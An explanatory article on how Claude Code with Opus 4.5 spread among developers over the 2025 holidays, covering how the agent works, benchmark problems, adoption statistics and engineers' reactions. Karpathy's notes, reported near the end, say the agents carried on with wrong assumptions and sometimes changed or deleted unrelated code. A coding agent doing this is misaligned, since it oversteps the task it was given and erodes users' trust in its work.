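# Claude Code with Opus 4.5 over the December 2025 holidays: how it spread and how prominent engineers reacted

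## What Claude Code and Opus 4.5 are

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, a language model that runs in a loop, reading files, editing code, running commands and reacting to the results. Programmers use it mainly from a text terminal. Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. Many software developers tried the two together over the year-end holidays, and several well-known engineers wrote publicly that the combination had changed their work, including OpenAI founding member Andrej Karpathy, Jaana Dogan of Google and Malte Ubl of the web-hosting company Vercel. Other engineers doubted that the gains were as large as they looked.

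Claude Code is nine months older than Opus 4.5. Anthropic announced it on 24 February 2025, in a post that LatestLY's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3.7 Sonnet Hybrid Reasoning Model* reproduced, and at first offered it only as a limited research preview. Anthropic's longer announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, described a program that could already search and read code, edit files, write and run tests, and send finished changes to GitHub, the site where many software projects keep their code. It also reported that in early testing Claude Code had finished, in a single pass, tasks that would take a person 45 minutes or more. The basic design was ten months old by the holidays, but Anthropic had since put newer models into it and kept adding to the software around them.

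### One task through the loop

A chat assistant answers a programming question with text. The programmer copies the code across, runs it, and comes back with the error message. A coding agent does the copying and the running as well. Anthropic gives a worked example in its documentation for developers, starting from the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". (A file with that name would normally hold the code that handles logins. A test is a short program that runs a piece of code and reports whether the result is right.)

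The model receives the request along with a list of the tools it may call. It first calls a tool to run the project's tests. Claude Code runs them and returns the results, which show three failures. The model then calls for the faulty file and the file that contains the tests, and Claude Code returns their contents. In its third output, the model edits auth.ts and reruns the tests, and all three now pass. Its fourth output is only a short message that the bug is gone. Claude Code continues the loop as long as the model's output contains a tool call, so the loop ends here.

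Real tasks often take more steps than this one. If the second test run had failed, the model would have received the error messages like any other result and could have tried another edit and another run. A larger request, such as restructuring the whole login module, can take dozens of tool calls. The user can interrupt at any point, or can start in "plan mode", where the model can read and search but can't edit the source files until the user has approved or amended a written plan. At the end, the user has a set of changed files to review. The model can also record the changes as a commit (one recorded set of changes) or open a pull request, which proposes them for colleagues to review before anyone merges them.

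The weakness of this stopping rule is that the loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, whether or not the work is any good. In the example, tests check the work, but Anthropic acknowledges in its glossary that without a check to run, "the only thing deciding the agent is finished is the agent itself".

### The harness

Everything in that example apart from the model belongs to the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and permissions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* makes the same distinction between Claude, the model, and Claude Code, the layer that supplies the tools and manages what text the model receives. The distinction matters when reading engineers' accounts because a better result can come from a better model or a better harness, and a user who gets both at once can't easily tell which one caused the improvement.

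Much of a harness's job is to manage the context window, the total amount of text a model can take in at once. Developers measure this text in tokens, chunks of a few characters each, and Anthropic gives Opus 4.5's window as 200,000 tokens. The request, the files the model has read and the output of every command all have to fit, and they accumulate during the session. One big file can use thousands of tokens. When the window is nearly full, Claude Code replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, which may leave out an instruction the user gave early on. A new session starts without any of the earlier conversation.

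Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md, a plain text file of standing instructions, at the start of every session. A typical entry, from Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code*, is "Use pnpm, not npm. Run tests before committing." (pnpm and npm are rival tools for installing packages.) The model may not follow such instructions, so users can also set up hooks, which are commands tied to a fixed event, such as running a formatting program after every file edit. The harness runs the hook every time, whatever the model's output. Anthropic gives the example of a rule against editing a project's .env file, where programmers often keep passwords. A hook can enforce this rule by blocking the edit, whereas the same rule in CLAUDE.md is only a request.

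A subagent is a helper that the main agent starts for a side job, such as searching many files for one function. It runs its own loop in its own context window and returns only a summary, so the files it reads don't fill up the main agent's window.

Permissions determine what the agent may do without asking. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before each file edit and shell command. Another mode allows edits but still asks about most commands, and users can also approve particular commands in advance. By late 2026, Claude Code usually starts in a mode where a separate model screens the agent's actions and blocks risky ones, so the user is rarely asked. Accounts from the holiday period describe a more hands-on process, in which users approved safe commands in advance to avoid interruptions.

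Finally, Claude Code can use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI tools to outside services. A program that follows the standard gives the model extra tools that let the agent, for example, query a company's database or post a message in Slack.

### Boris Cherny's advice

Boris Cherny, the engineer who created Claude Code, described how he uses it in a series of posts on X in early January 2026. InfoQ's *Inside the Development Workflow of Claude Code's Creator* (2026) collected the posts and some later clarifications.

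When Cherny wants a pull request, he opens plan mode and goes back and forth with the model until he likes the plan. Then he switches to the mode that accepts edits without asking, and he says Claude can usually do the job in one attempt.

Cherny's most important tip is to give the model a way to check its own work, such as a command, a set of tests, or a browser. For changes to the web version of Claude Code, the agent opens Chrome, tries out the interface, and keeps correcting until it works. Cherny, who created the tool, estimates that such checks improve the quality of the final result by a factor of two to three. Neither InfoQ nor The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team* (2026), which also summarised the tips, reports any measurement behind this estimate, and it's not obvious how one would measure quality in multiples. It is easier to believe that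 checks improve the result than that they improve it by this much, since without them the only sign that the work is correct is the model's own claim.

He also runs five sessions at once in the terminal on his laptop, and another five to ten on Anthropic's website. Each local session works in its own copy of the code, so the agents don't overwrite each other's edits. Cherny abandons 10 to 20% of the sessions because something unexpected happens. Losing one matters less when a dozen others are running than it would to someone who had set up a single session and waited for it.

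Cherny says he doesn't customise Claude Code, because it works well as it comes, though he does have a hook that tidies the formatting after each edit. He and Claude also use a stored command dozens of times a day to commit code and open a pull request. Each team at Anthropic records the model's mistakes in a CLAUDE.md file, and his team's file is about 2,500 tokens long. When Cherny reviews a colleague's pull request and finds something that belongs in the file, he tags Claude in a comment to have it added. He almost never turns off permission prompts altogether, except for long tasks inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where a wrong command can do little damage.

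Cherny used Opus 4.5 with "thinking" for all his coding. In this mode, the model works through a problem step by step before it answers. Sonnet, Anthropic's smaller and cheaper line of models, responds faster, but Cherny found Opus quicker overall and better at using tools.

### The release of Opus 4.5

Opus 4.5 cost developers who pay by the token $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Willison (2025) noted on the day of the release, in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, that the previous Opus had cost $15 and $75. Sonnet 4.5 cost $3 and $15, so Opus went from five times the price of Sonnet to less than twice.

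Monthly subscribers instead have limits on how much they can use a model in a given period, and Anthropic loosened these on the same day. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the company removed the special caps on Opus and raised the overall limits on two of its more expensive plans, Max and Team Premium, so that those subscribers got roughly as many Opus tokens as they'd previously had Sonnet tokens. Claude Code itself also changed a little. Plan mode now began with clarifying questions and wrote the plan to an editable file, and a desktop app let people run several sessions side by side.

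Anthropic backed its claims for the model partly with results from a difficult two-hour take-home test that it gives to candidates for performance engineering jobs. Opus 4.5 scored higher than any human candidate ever had, though according to a footnote, that score came from running several attempts in parallel and selecting among them. When the model worked inside Claude Code with no time limit, it equalled the best human candidate.

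The most widely repeated figure about Opus 4.5 was its score on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Anthropic reported 80.9%, compared with 77.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and 77.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (Kanchwala, 2025, *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5*). eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.5 Sets New Bar for Coding AI* reported that no model had passed 80% before.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Each began as a real bug report or request on GitHub that a human programmer later resolved. The model gets the text of the report and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a change. It never sees the tests used to judge that change. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, and others check that nothing else has broken. The model gets credit only if every test passes. The benchmark therefore measures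 how well a model makes small, well-defined repairs to existing code, which is a different task from building a new system from a short description, as several of the holiday users did.

SWE-bench Verified has since lost its value. OpenAI, which assembled its 500 problems in 2024, explained why it dropped the test in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its engineers audited 138 problems that one of its older models had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Often the tests required details that the problem text never mentioned. In one case they required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name, or no such function, would fail.

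The other trouble was that models had seen answers in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, including Opus 4.5, about the benchmark's problems, and all three could reproduce human-written fixes or details of the problem text for some of them. Opus 4.5 named the file and method changed by a fix to an astronomy library, and quoted a comment from the code word for word. (OpenAI competes with Anthropic, but its own GPT-5.2 did the same kind of thing.)

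The gap between 80.9% and 77.2% therefore means little. It is about 18 problems out of 500, of which at least 82 are faulty, and models had already seen an unknown number of the others. OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later reported that the leading models' scores on its public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog on language models, ran into the same difficulty in practice. He had early access to Opus 4.5 for a weekend and used it in Claude Code on sqlite-utils, his own database tool. The model did most of the work across 20 commits, which touched 39 files and added about 2,000 lines. His access ended on Sunday evening with some of the work unfinished, so he switched back to Sonnet 4.5 and kept up the same pace. He still thought Opus 4.5 was an excellent model, but he couldn't say with confidence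 that his tasks had shown a real difference between the two. He concluded that production coding of this kind was a poorer way to test a new model than he'd expected. This was only one programmer's weekend on a project he already knew well, but it suggests that any jump in ability wasn't immediately obvious to every expert.

As of December 2026, Claude Code defaults to a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic recommends another, Claude Fable 5.2, for the hardest projects (Osmani, 2026, *Which Claude model should you build with?*). Opus 4.5 is due to retire on 22 January 2027, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

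## How use spread over the holidays, and how far

Opus 4.5 had been out for a month when the best-known posts about it appeared. Gergely Orosz wrote in *When AI writes almost all code, what happens to software engineering?* (2026) that the year-end break gave developers a chance to step back from their jobs and play around with side projects. Orosz writes *The Pragmatic Engineer*, a newsletter about the software industry for engineers and their managers. For months he had meant to build an admin panel for the newsletter and a way for larger companies to buy group subscriptions without his help.

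### Double limits from 25 to 31 December

Anthropic doubled subscribers' five-hour and weekly usage limits from the start of 25 December to the end of 31 December (UTC), according to its *Holiday 2025 Usage Promotion* (2025). It also reset everyone's weekly usage at the start, so subscribers who had reached their weekly limit on Christmas Eve could continue the next day.

The offer doubled usage limits on the Claude website, in Claude Code and in Claude's extension for the Chrome browser. It cost nothing extra, and people who signed up during the week got it too. It covered only the individual plans, Pro and Max, so it gave programmers more room for side projects on a personal subscription but not on an employer's Team or Enterprise account.

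OpenAI made a similar offer, doubling the usage limits on Codex, its coding agent, until 1 January, according to Geo News' *AI coding assistant Codex and Claude's usage limits increased amid Christmas holiday* (2025).

Thorsten Ball wrote in *Joy & Curiosity #69* in January that Anthropic's $200 monthly plan was heavily subsidised. He said many users had only just learned this, when Anthropic stopped other companies' programs from running on Claude Code subscriptions. Ball is an engineer on Amp, a competing agent, so he had a commercial reason to bring it up. Still, a flat fee lets subscribers experiment heavily for a week at no extra cost, unlike users who pay by the token.

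### The posts

Karpathy wrote on 26 December that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. The next day Cherny reported that he had landed 259 pull requests containing 497 commits in the previous thirty days, adding 40,000 lines of code and removing 38,000. He said Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had written every line. Willison (2025) copied the figures to his blog.

That is between eight and nine pull requests a day, weekends included. The lines added and deleted nearly cancel, so the code grew by only about 2,000 lines, or eight per pull request. Those totals could come from a month of rewriting and simplifying existing code, which can be valuable, or from a month in which the agent kept redoing its own earlier attempts. Outsiders can't check which it was because Claude Code's source is closed. Orosz raised this objection himself, but he knows Cherny and believed him, partly because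 his own experience was similar.

Orosz pushed a few hundred lines to production over the break, using both Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He prompted the model, reviewed the output, checked that the tests passed, and prompted again. He then tried working from his phone, connecting the web version of Claude Code to his GitHub account and typing instructions into the Claude app. The agent changed the code and opened pull requests, and GitHub automatically ran the tests that the agent couldn't. Orosz reviewed and merged the changes while travelling.

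Orosz cautioned that this was "low-risk work" and that automated tests covered all the business logic. By then he was letting Claude Code write everything he committed, in popular languages and frameworks that are common in models' training data. He expected agents to write 90% or more of the code for many teams during 2026, first at startups and in new projects, where there is no existing code to understand.

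Orosz's article came out on 6 January and collected posts by several other engineers, including Ubl and Dogan. Dogan said Claude Code had regenerated a team's work in an hour. Orosz also quoted Ball, who said the holiday season "really woke something up" and that part of him wanted to tell everyone he'd told them so.

On 12 January Anthropic launched Cowork, which gives people who don't program a friendlier interface to the same kind of agent. Some of them were already using Claude Code for tasks such as recovering wedding photos from a corrupted hard drive or compiling expense reports.

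The story reached the general press on 17 January, when Olson (2026), in *Claude Is Taking the AI World by Storm*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that many coders had spent the holidays on a "Claude bender". The article included Ubl's account of doing a year's project in a week. It also covered Andrew Duca, who runs the cryptocurrency tax company Awaken Tax and has coded since middle school. Duca estimated that Claude Code made him five times more productive, and he had dropped a plan to hire more engineers. He also found it scary that a program could so easily do what he had spent his life learning.

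Two days later Ryan Dahl, who created Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, posted that "the era of humans writing code is over". He added that software engineers still had work to do, but that this work wasn't typing out syntax. The post had 7.25 million views by early February.

### Who had something to sell

Several of these people worked for companies that sell AI tools. Cherny was describing his own product. Dogan works for Google, which competes with Anthropic, and Ball's employer sells a rival agent. Ubl is chief technology officer of Vercel, which hosts websites and apps that people build with such tools and has its own coding agent.

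A Google engineer who praises Claude Code is promoting a competitor's product, which makes her praise of it more believable. But she and Ball still gain if more programmers decide that coding agents in general are worth paying for.

Orosz anticipated this objection and named two engineers with no tie to an AI vendor. One was David Heinemeier Hansson, who created Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for building websites. On 2 December he was still praising the practice of typing Ruby code by hand, which he called a luxury and possibly soon a lost art. By 6 January, Orosz reported that Heinemeier Hansson had reversed his stance on AI because the models had improved. Heinemeier Hansson had told Ball in an interview that he didn't believe the hype and that agents couldn't write code he liked. Roughly six weeks later, he was telling his employees how to use agents.

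The other was Adam Wathan, creator of Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling web pages. In the same weeks, he announced that he had just laid off some of the most talented people he'd ever worked with, which set off an argument about whether AI was undercutting his business. One commenter whom Ball quoted thought it was, because Tailwind made money from products like ready-made page components, which an agent can now generate on request.

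These engineers have no ties to the vendor, but they aren't typical, because all of them are unusually experienced. Also, people who tried Claude Code over Christmas and were unimpressed had little reason to post about it.

### Web traffic, users and revenue

Olson relied on web traffic as evidence of how far the enthusiasm had spread. Similarweb, which estimates visits to websites, found that Claude's total web audience in December was more than twice that of a year earlier. Sensor Tower, a similar firm, found that Claude's daily desktop visitors in the first weeks of January were up 12% from December.

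Neither figure is much evidence about Claude Code, because terminal sessions don't count as website visits. December also includes the week when the fewest people work, so some of the rise in January would probably have happened anyway. Claude was also starting from a low base. According to Similarweb, it had about 2.0% of the traffic to AI chatbot sites at the end of 2025, up from 1.6% early in the year, while ChatGPT had 68% and Google's Gemini had 18%.

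Anthropic's own disclosures are more relevant. *Claude Code*, a profile by Amplifying, a research group that tracks coding agents, collects them. In February 2026, Anthropic said Claude Code's run-rate revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was more than $2.5 billion. It also said that business subscriptions had quadrupled and weekly active users had doubled since the start of January.

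It didn't say how many users that was. The starting date also makes the growth look larger, because many people who use the tool at work are away on New Year's Day. The quadrupling of business subscriptions is harder to explain by the holidays, because companies don't cancel their subscriptions over Christmas. Anthropic's October filing for its stock-market listing included no newer revenue or user figure for Claude Code.

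In an interview with Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*, Cherny listed Uber, Netflix, Spotify and Salesforce among Claude Code's corporate users. Nolan also reported that Microsoft's major engineering teams had widely adopted it, although Microsoft sells a competitor, GitHub Copilot. Nolan doesn't say how many engineers at these companies used Claude Code, or how often.

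### 4% of public commits

The most quoted measure of the spread came from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. In *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, published on 5 February, O'Laughlin, Ontiveros and Nanos (2026) estimated that Claude Code was writing 4% of all public commits on GitHub and forecast that it would write more than 20% of daily commits by the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis also sells a financial model of Anthropic, which the article promoted. Anthropic repeated the 4% figure and said it was double the previous month's, which would put Claude Code at around 2% just after the holidays.

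Anyone can make this kind of estimate because Claude Code adds the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to the message of each commit it makes. The version-control system Git treats that line as naming an additional author, and GitHub makes it searchable in public projects. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) collected every such commit from Claude Code's first 13 months, a total of 7,786,771 from 185,517 different authors.

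The method misses a good deal:

- It can't see private repositories, where companies usually keep their own code.
- Users can switch the signature off with one setting.
- Many teams "squash" a pull request when they merge it, which combines its commits into one and can drop the signature.
- A programmer who lets Claude edit the files but makes the commit by hand leaves no signature either.
- People who ran Opus 4.5 inside another company's agent, such as Amp, don't show up as Claude Code users.

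For these reasons Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* treats all its counts as minimums. The counts are also noisy because GitHub returns only approximate totals for large searches, which Amplifying warns can swing by 30 to 40% between runs. LangPop's *The AI coding tool index* (2026) reports that a search for Claude's commits in July 2026 returned about 9.5 million, and the same search seconds later returned about 11 million.

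The percentage of signed commits can also overstate Claude Code's role. A signature shows that Claude Code contributed to a commit, but the programmer may have written part of it. The percentage also measures the share of commits, not the share of programmers. *Agentic Delegation* found an average of roughly 40 signed commits per programmer over 13 months, whereas Cherny made 497 in one month. A few thousand people working at his pace could raise the percentage without any change in what most developers did.

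These data are least reliable for comparing agents. LangPop found about 20 times as many commits from Claude Code as from the next agent in July 2026. But Codex doesn't sign its commits by default, so this kind of search misses much of its use.

### The 20% forecast

The forecast needs counts of both Claude Code's commits and all public commits. AI Focus' *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) gives both for one week in late September 2025 and one in mid-March 2026. Between those weeks, Claude Code's weekly commits rose about fourteenfold. Total public commits doubled, perhaps partly because of coding agents, so Claude Code's share rose about sevenfold. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) and LangPop count Claude Code's commits later in the year, but neither gives a matching total for all public commits.

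| Week | Commits signed by Claude Code | All public commits | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 29 September 2025 | 180,000 | 27.7 million | 0.7% | AI Focus |
| Early February 2026 | not given | not given | 4% | O'Laughlin and colleagues |
| From 16 March 2026 | 2.6 million | 57.8 million | 4.5% | AI Focus |
| From 26 July 2026 | 4.1 million | not given | not given | LangPop |
| To 8 November 2026 | 3.2 million | not given | not given | Amplifying |
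| From 23 November 2026 | 3.8 million | not given | not given | Amplifying |

The forecast looks well off. If total public commits had not grown since March, 3.8 million a week would be 6.6% of them. For 3.8 million to be 20%, public GitHub would have to produce only 19 million commits a week, fewer than it did before Opus 4.5 existed. The forecast would be about right if two out of three Claude Code commits carried no signature and the total had stopped growing in March. Some commits certainly do lose their signatures, but the total was rising fast.

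Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) quotes Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, who said in April that the site had gone from 1 billion commits in all of 2025 to 275 million a week. That is nearly five times AI Focus's public total for mid-March, so Daigle was presumably counting private repositories too. Claude Code's signed public commits would be under 2% of his figure, though the comparison is unfair because it leaves out Claude Code's private commits.

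Claude Code's share of pull requests is very different from its share of commits. Amplifying found Claude Code's mark on 17.5% of all public pull requests opened by people and programs on 30 November 2026. The share was 16.9% in a separate sample of 1,990 recent pull requests, and 20.7% in a larger set of samples up to 8 November. The SemiAnalysis number is therefore close to right for pull requests, though SemiAnalysis didn't mention them in its forecast. Amplifying considers pull requests the fairer unit because each is roughly one task, while the number of commits per task varies widely between agents. Many ordinary commits are also made without a pull request, which may account for part of the gap between the two measures.

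In the same series, about 7,700 public pull requests a week carried Claude Code's mark in September 2025, and 18,800 in December. By late November 2026 the count was 1.9 million a week, about a hundred times the December figure. Even if the counts have large errors, nearly all of the growth came after the holiday posts that made Claude Code famous.

### What was common among developers

Surveys and project counts show that AI coding was less widespread than programmers' posts on X suggested in January, when a reader could easily have concluded that everyone had stopped writing code by hand. In Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, which O'Laughlin and colleagues cite, 31% used coding agents. When Dahl declared the era of human-written code over, at least 95% of public commits had no Claude Code signature.

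Counting projects instead of commits prevents one prolific user from adding thousands to the total from a single repository. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for signs of any coding agent, such as a CLAUDE.md file, a signed commit or a pull request from an agent's account. It estimated that 22% to 29% of the projects had used one by 21 February 2026. The same team's *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) put the figure at 15% to 19% in mid-October.

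Adoption rose quickly from the spring of 2025, slowed between September and December, and picked up sharply at the start of 2026. An earlier version of the study had reported hints of a slowdown, which the new data reversed. The upturn is the best evidence that something changed around the holidays among developers at large, not just those posting about it. Robbes and colleagues consider it consistent with the better models of late 2025, such as Opus 4.5. The timing is equally consistent with free time, doubled usage limits and endorsements from well-known people.

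A project counts as a user if it has a single trace of an agent, so "adoption" here can mean very little use. Among projects with agent files and at least ten commits since those files appeared, 27% had no commits identifiable as an agent's, and only 18% showed traces of an agent in at least a fifth of their commits. Some of the 27% were surely hiding their use of agents, and others may have added a CLAUDE.md file and done nothing more.

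Use also varied widely between organisations. About 26% of Microsoft's projects in the sample contained agent files, compared with 10% of Google's, 4% from Kubernetes, the system many companies use to run their servers, and 2% from the infrastructure company HashiCorp. Microsoft and Google both sell coding agents, so selling one may not be enough to explain Microsoft's lead.

Coding agents were far more common in new projects than in old ones. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in early April on 12,794 projects started after 29 August 2025. About 72% of these had traces of an agent, compared with 26% of the older projects. Among new projects with agent files, 41% had visible AI assistance in more than a fifth of their commits, twice the proportion among older ones. Claude Code was the most popular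 agent, appearing in about three times as many projects as Copilot.

The 72% is probably too high for new software in general. To enter the sample, a project needed at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and ten stars (bookmarks from other GitHub users). A project that reaches those numbers within a few months is more likely to have used an agent, as Robbes and colleagues acknowledge. Many of the new projects were tools for AI agents, built by the people keenest on agents. One developer had created more repositories with agent traces than Microsoft had.

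The count of individual commits made with agents, however, is probably too low. The median commit with no sign of an agent added 10 lines in the older projects and 29 in the new ones. Robbes and colleagues find it implausible that programmers working by hand suddenly began writing so much more at a time, and suspect that many of those commits came from agents but weren't labeled.

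## Andrej Karpathy: feeling behind as a programmer

Andrej Karpathy joined OpenAI's founding team in 2015 and ran AI at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. Yang (2026) reports in *卡帕西辟谣：我没从Anthropic离职* ("Karpathy denies the rumour: I haven't left Anthropic") that he went back to OpenAI in 2023 and left in 2024 to start Eureka Labs, an AI education company. In February 2025 he coined the term "vibe coding" for building software by prompting a model without reading the code closely.

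Karpathy didn't work for any company that sold a coding agent when he wrote his holiday posts, and Fortune (2026) still called him an independent researcher in March. On 19 May 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026) to start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the huge training runs that give a model its basic knowledge. (The rumour in Yang's headline began in July, when Karpathy cut his X profile to one line.) Anything he has said about Claude since May therefore comes from an employee.

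### October 2025: "net unhelpful"

Ten weeks before the holiday post, Karpathy had sounded more skeptical of agents. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he objected to people calling 2025 the year of agents and said this would instead be the decade of agents.

People remembered Karpathy's line "they just don't work". The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* later described this as "calling AI agents useless", which overstates it. Karpathy was talking about agents that could replace an employee or an intern. About a minute earlier, he had called Claude and Codex "extremely impressive" and said he used them every day. Willison (2026) noticed at the time that he and Karpathy meant different things by "agent", and that coding agents which run tools in a loop had already arrived.

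But Karpathy was also harsh about coding agents. He had just released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a small ChatGPT-style chatbot. It took him a little over a month, and he wrote on X that Claude Code and Codex had been "net unhelpful".

He gave Patel the example of nanochat, which trains its model on eight chips at once. Each chip works out its own adjustments to the model (the gradients), and the chips have to combine them before the next step. Most people do this with a component of PyTorch, the standard library for this work, that combines them automatically. Karpathy didn't need it and had written his own routine, but the agents kept trying to put the standard component back in. They also added error handling he didn't want, called outdated functions and bloated the code. He could clean up their code, but then they weren't saving him any work.

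They did better on two other parts of the project. He partly vibe-coded a report, where mistakes wouldn't matter much. They also helped him rewrite the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, in Rust, a language he was fairly new to. He already had a Python version that he fully understood, and tests to compare it with the Rust one.

He said this was because the models had been trained on a lot of ordinary code and kept misinterpreting his code as ordinary. For most work he preferred autocomplete, where he typed the first few letters in the right place and the model finished the line.

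### The post of 26 December

Karpathy opened his post by saying that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Four days later, Jorge Manrubia, a programmer who liked the post, asked whom Karpathy was behind, and answered in *Back to the starting line* (Manrubia, 2025) that everyone had gone back to the start together. The rest of Karpathy's post suggests that he felt behind the tools more than behind other people. He wrote that programmers were contributing less and less of the code themselves, and that he wasn't getting what he could out of the software that wrote the rest.

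He then claimed that he could be ten times more powerful if he properly combined the tools that had become available over roughly the past year. This was a guess about a gain he hadn't made, and he gave no measurement or example. The post didn't name Claude Code or Opus 4.5.

Karpathy then wrote the most contentious line, that "a failure to claim the boost feels decidedly like skill issue". "Skill issue" is video game slang that players use to tell a loser not to blame the game. Karpathy was talking about himself, but the phrase applies just as easily to anyone who tries an agent and gets nothing from it.

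Karpathy finished by comparing the technology to a powerful alien tool handed around without a manual. He said programmers had a new layer to master on top of ordinary programming, and listed about sixteen parts of it, including subagents, permissions, hooks and MCP. Anthropic does document all of these at length, but documentation could not give him a reliable sense of when the model would fail. He described the models as "fundamentally stochastic, fallible, unintelligible and changing", and a user who has learned how one model behaves may have to start again with the next.

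In follow-up posts he compared using an agent to pointing an unfamiliar weapon. Mostly it shoots pellets or misfires, and once in a while, if you hold it just right, a laser melts your problem. He also called Opus 4.5 very good and wrote that anyone who hadn't kept up over the last 30 days already had a "deprecated world view". (Programmers call a feature deprecated when it still exists but they should stop using it.)

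Opus 4.5 was about a month old, so his cutoff fell close to its release. By this standard, his own interview with Patel was well out of date. The standard is flawed because it excludes every bad experience more than a month old, whether or not the new model has fixed what went wrong. Macha, a commenter in a Hacker News thread started by bigwheels (2026), recalled hearing for two years that the tools were really good now before finding one worth the time in early 2026. Macha understood why people who had heard this six times had stopped listening.

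### Taking over the lights

Karpathy's best-known holiday experiment was with his house. Another user had got Claude to work out how to control an oven, so Karpathy tried Claude Code on his home automation system, made by Lutron. It went like this:

1. The agent found the Lutron controllers on his home wifi network.
2. It checked them for open ports (the numbered channels on which a device accepts connections), connected, and identified the devices and the software they were running.
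3. It searched the internet and found the PDF for his system.
4. It told him which button to press on the control panel, so that the system would pair with the computer and issue the certificates needed to log in.
5. It connected and listed everything in the house, including lights, shades, temperature controls and motion sensors.
6. It turned his kitchen lights on and off to check that this all worked.

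He then began vibe coding his own control program and said he was throwing out Lutron's slow iPhone app.

An intruder couldn't easily have done the same, because step 4 needs someone in the house to hold down a physical button. Karpathy added that many other home devices probably have no such protection.

The demonstration is impressive, but it does little to address his complaints from October. The agent had a manual to follow and no existing code to fit into, and its success could be checked immediately in the kitchen. The difficulty with nanochat was that Karpathy's code departed from common practice.

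### The notes of 26 January

A month later Karpathy posted a long set of notes on X. A Hacker News user shared them as *A few random notes from Claude coding quite a bit* (bigwheels, 2026), and the post drew 847 comments. Karpathy wrote that in November he had done about 80% of his coding by hand and with autocomplete, and 20% with agents. In December he did 80% with agents and 20% through edits and touch-ups. He called this the biggest change to how he worked in about two decades of programming, and guessed that it was happening to a double-digit percentage of engineers.

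Karpathy didn't say whether his percentages referred to lines of code, hours or tasks, which would all give different numbers. His 80% figure for manual coding in November also included autocomplete, so a model was already writing some of that code. Still, imprecise counting wouldn't explain a reversal within a few weeks.

Karpathy thought the talk of no longer needing a code editor was overblown. He kept a few Claude Code sessions open on the left of his screen and an editor on the right, and advised people to watch the models "like a hawk" on any code they cared about. Instead of simple syntax mistakes, the models now made conceptual errors of the kind "a slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev might do". Most often, a model made a wrong assumption and carried on without checking. It didn't ask for clarification or push back when it should have. It might write 1,000 lines, then cut them to 100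 when he suggested a simpler way. Sometimes it changed or deleted comments and code unrelated to the task. These problems persisted despite his attempts to fix them with instructions in CLAUDE.md.

Much of this list repeats what he told Patel. In both October and January, the agents bloated his code and misunderstood what he wanted. In October he concluded that they weren't worth using on nanochat. By January they did enough good work to outweigh these faults, and he called them a "net huge improvement" and said he could hardly imagine going back. He was particularly struck that they kept trying long after a person would have given up for the day.

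Karpathy had also noticed that he was slowly losing the ability to write code by hand. He thought this mattered less than it might seem, because writing and reading code are separate abilities and he could still review it. The engineer Addy Osmani, in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, was less comfortable. He had recently skimmed and merged a feature that Claude wrote, and three days later couldn't explain how it worked. His problem was slightly different from Karpathy's, because he could still read the code but had stopped reading it carefully, which is easy to do when the tests pass.

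Karpathy expected 2026 to bring a "slopacolypse", a flood of low-quality output across GitHub, newsletters, research papers and social media. He also expected plenty of "AI hype productivity theater" alongside the real improvements. According to Osmani, Cherny predicted that the flood would not come because models would get better at writing clean code and fixing bad code.

Karpathy wrote in his notes that the main effect was doing more things rather than working faster. He took on projects that wouldn't have been worth the effort before and worked on code he hadn't previously known enough to handle. This makes the tenfold figure even harder to pin down, because there is no "before" time for a project he would never have started. It also means that ten times the output needn't be worth ten times as much. If a program wasn't worth a weekend of his time in 2024, it's worth less than a weekend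 now, however quickly the agent builds it. But some of the projects that only his lack of knowledge had ruled out could be very valuable.

### "Basically didn't work before December"

By late February Karpathy had gone further, writing that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post that Willison (2026) copied to his blog. He credited better models, which stayed coherent for longer and kept working on large tasks. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* describes his example, a dashboard for analysing video. He described what he wanted in plain English, and the agent built it in 30 minutes, solving the problems it ran into. Three months earlier, he said, it would have taken him a weekend.

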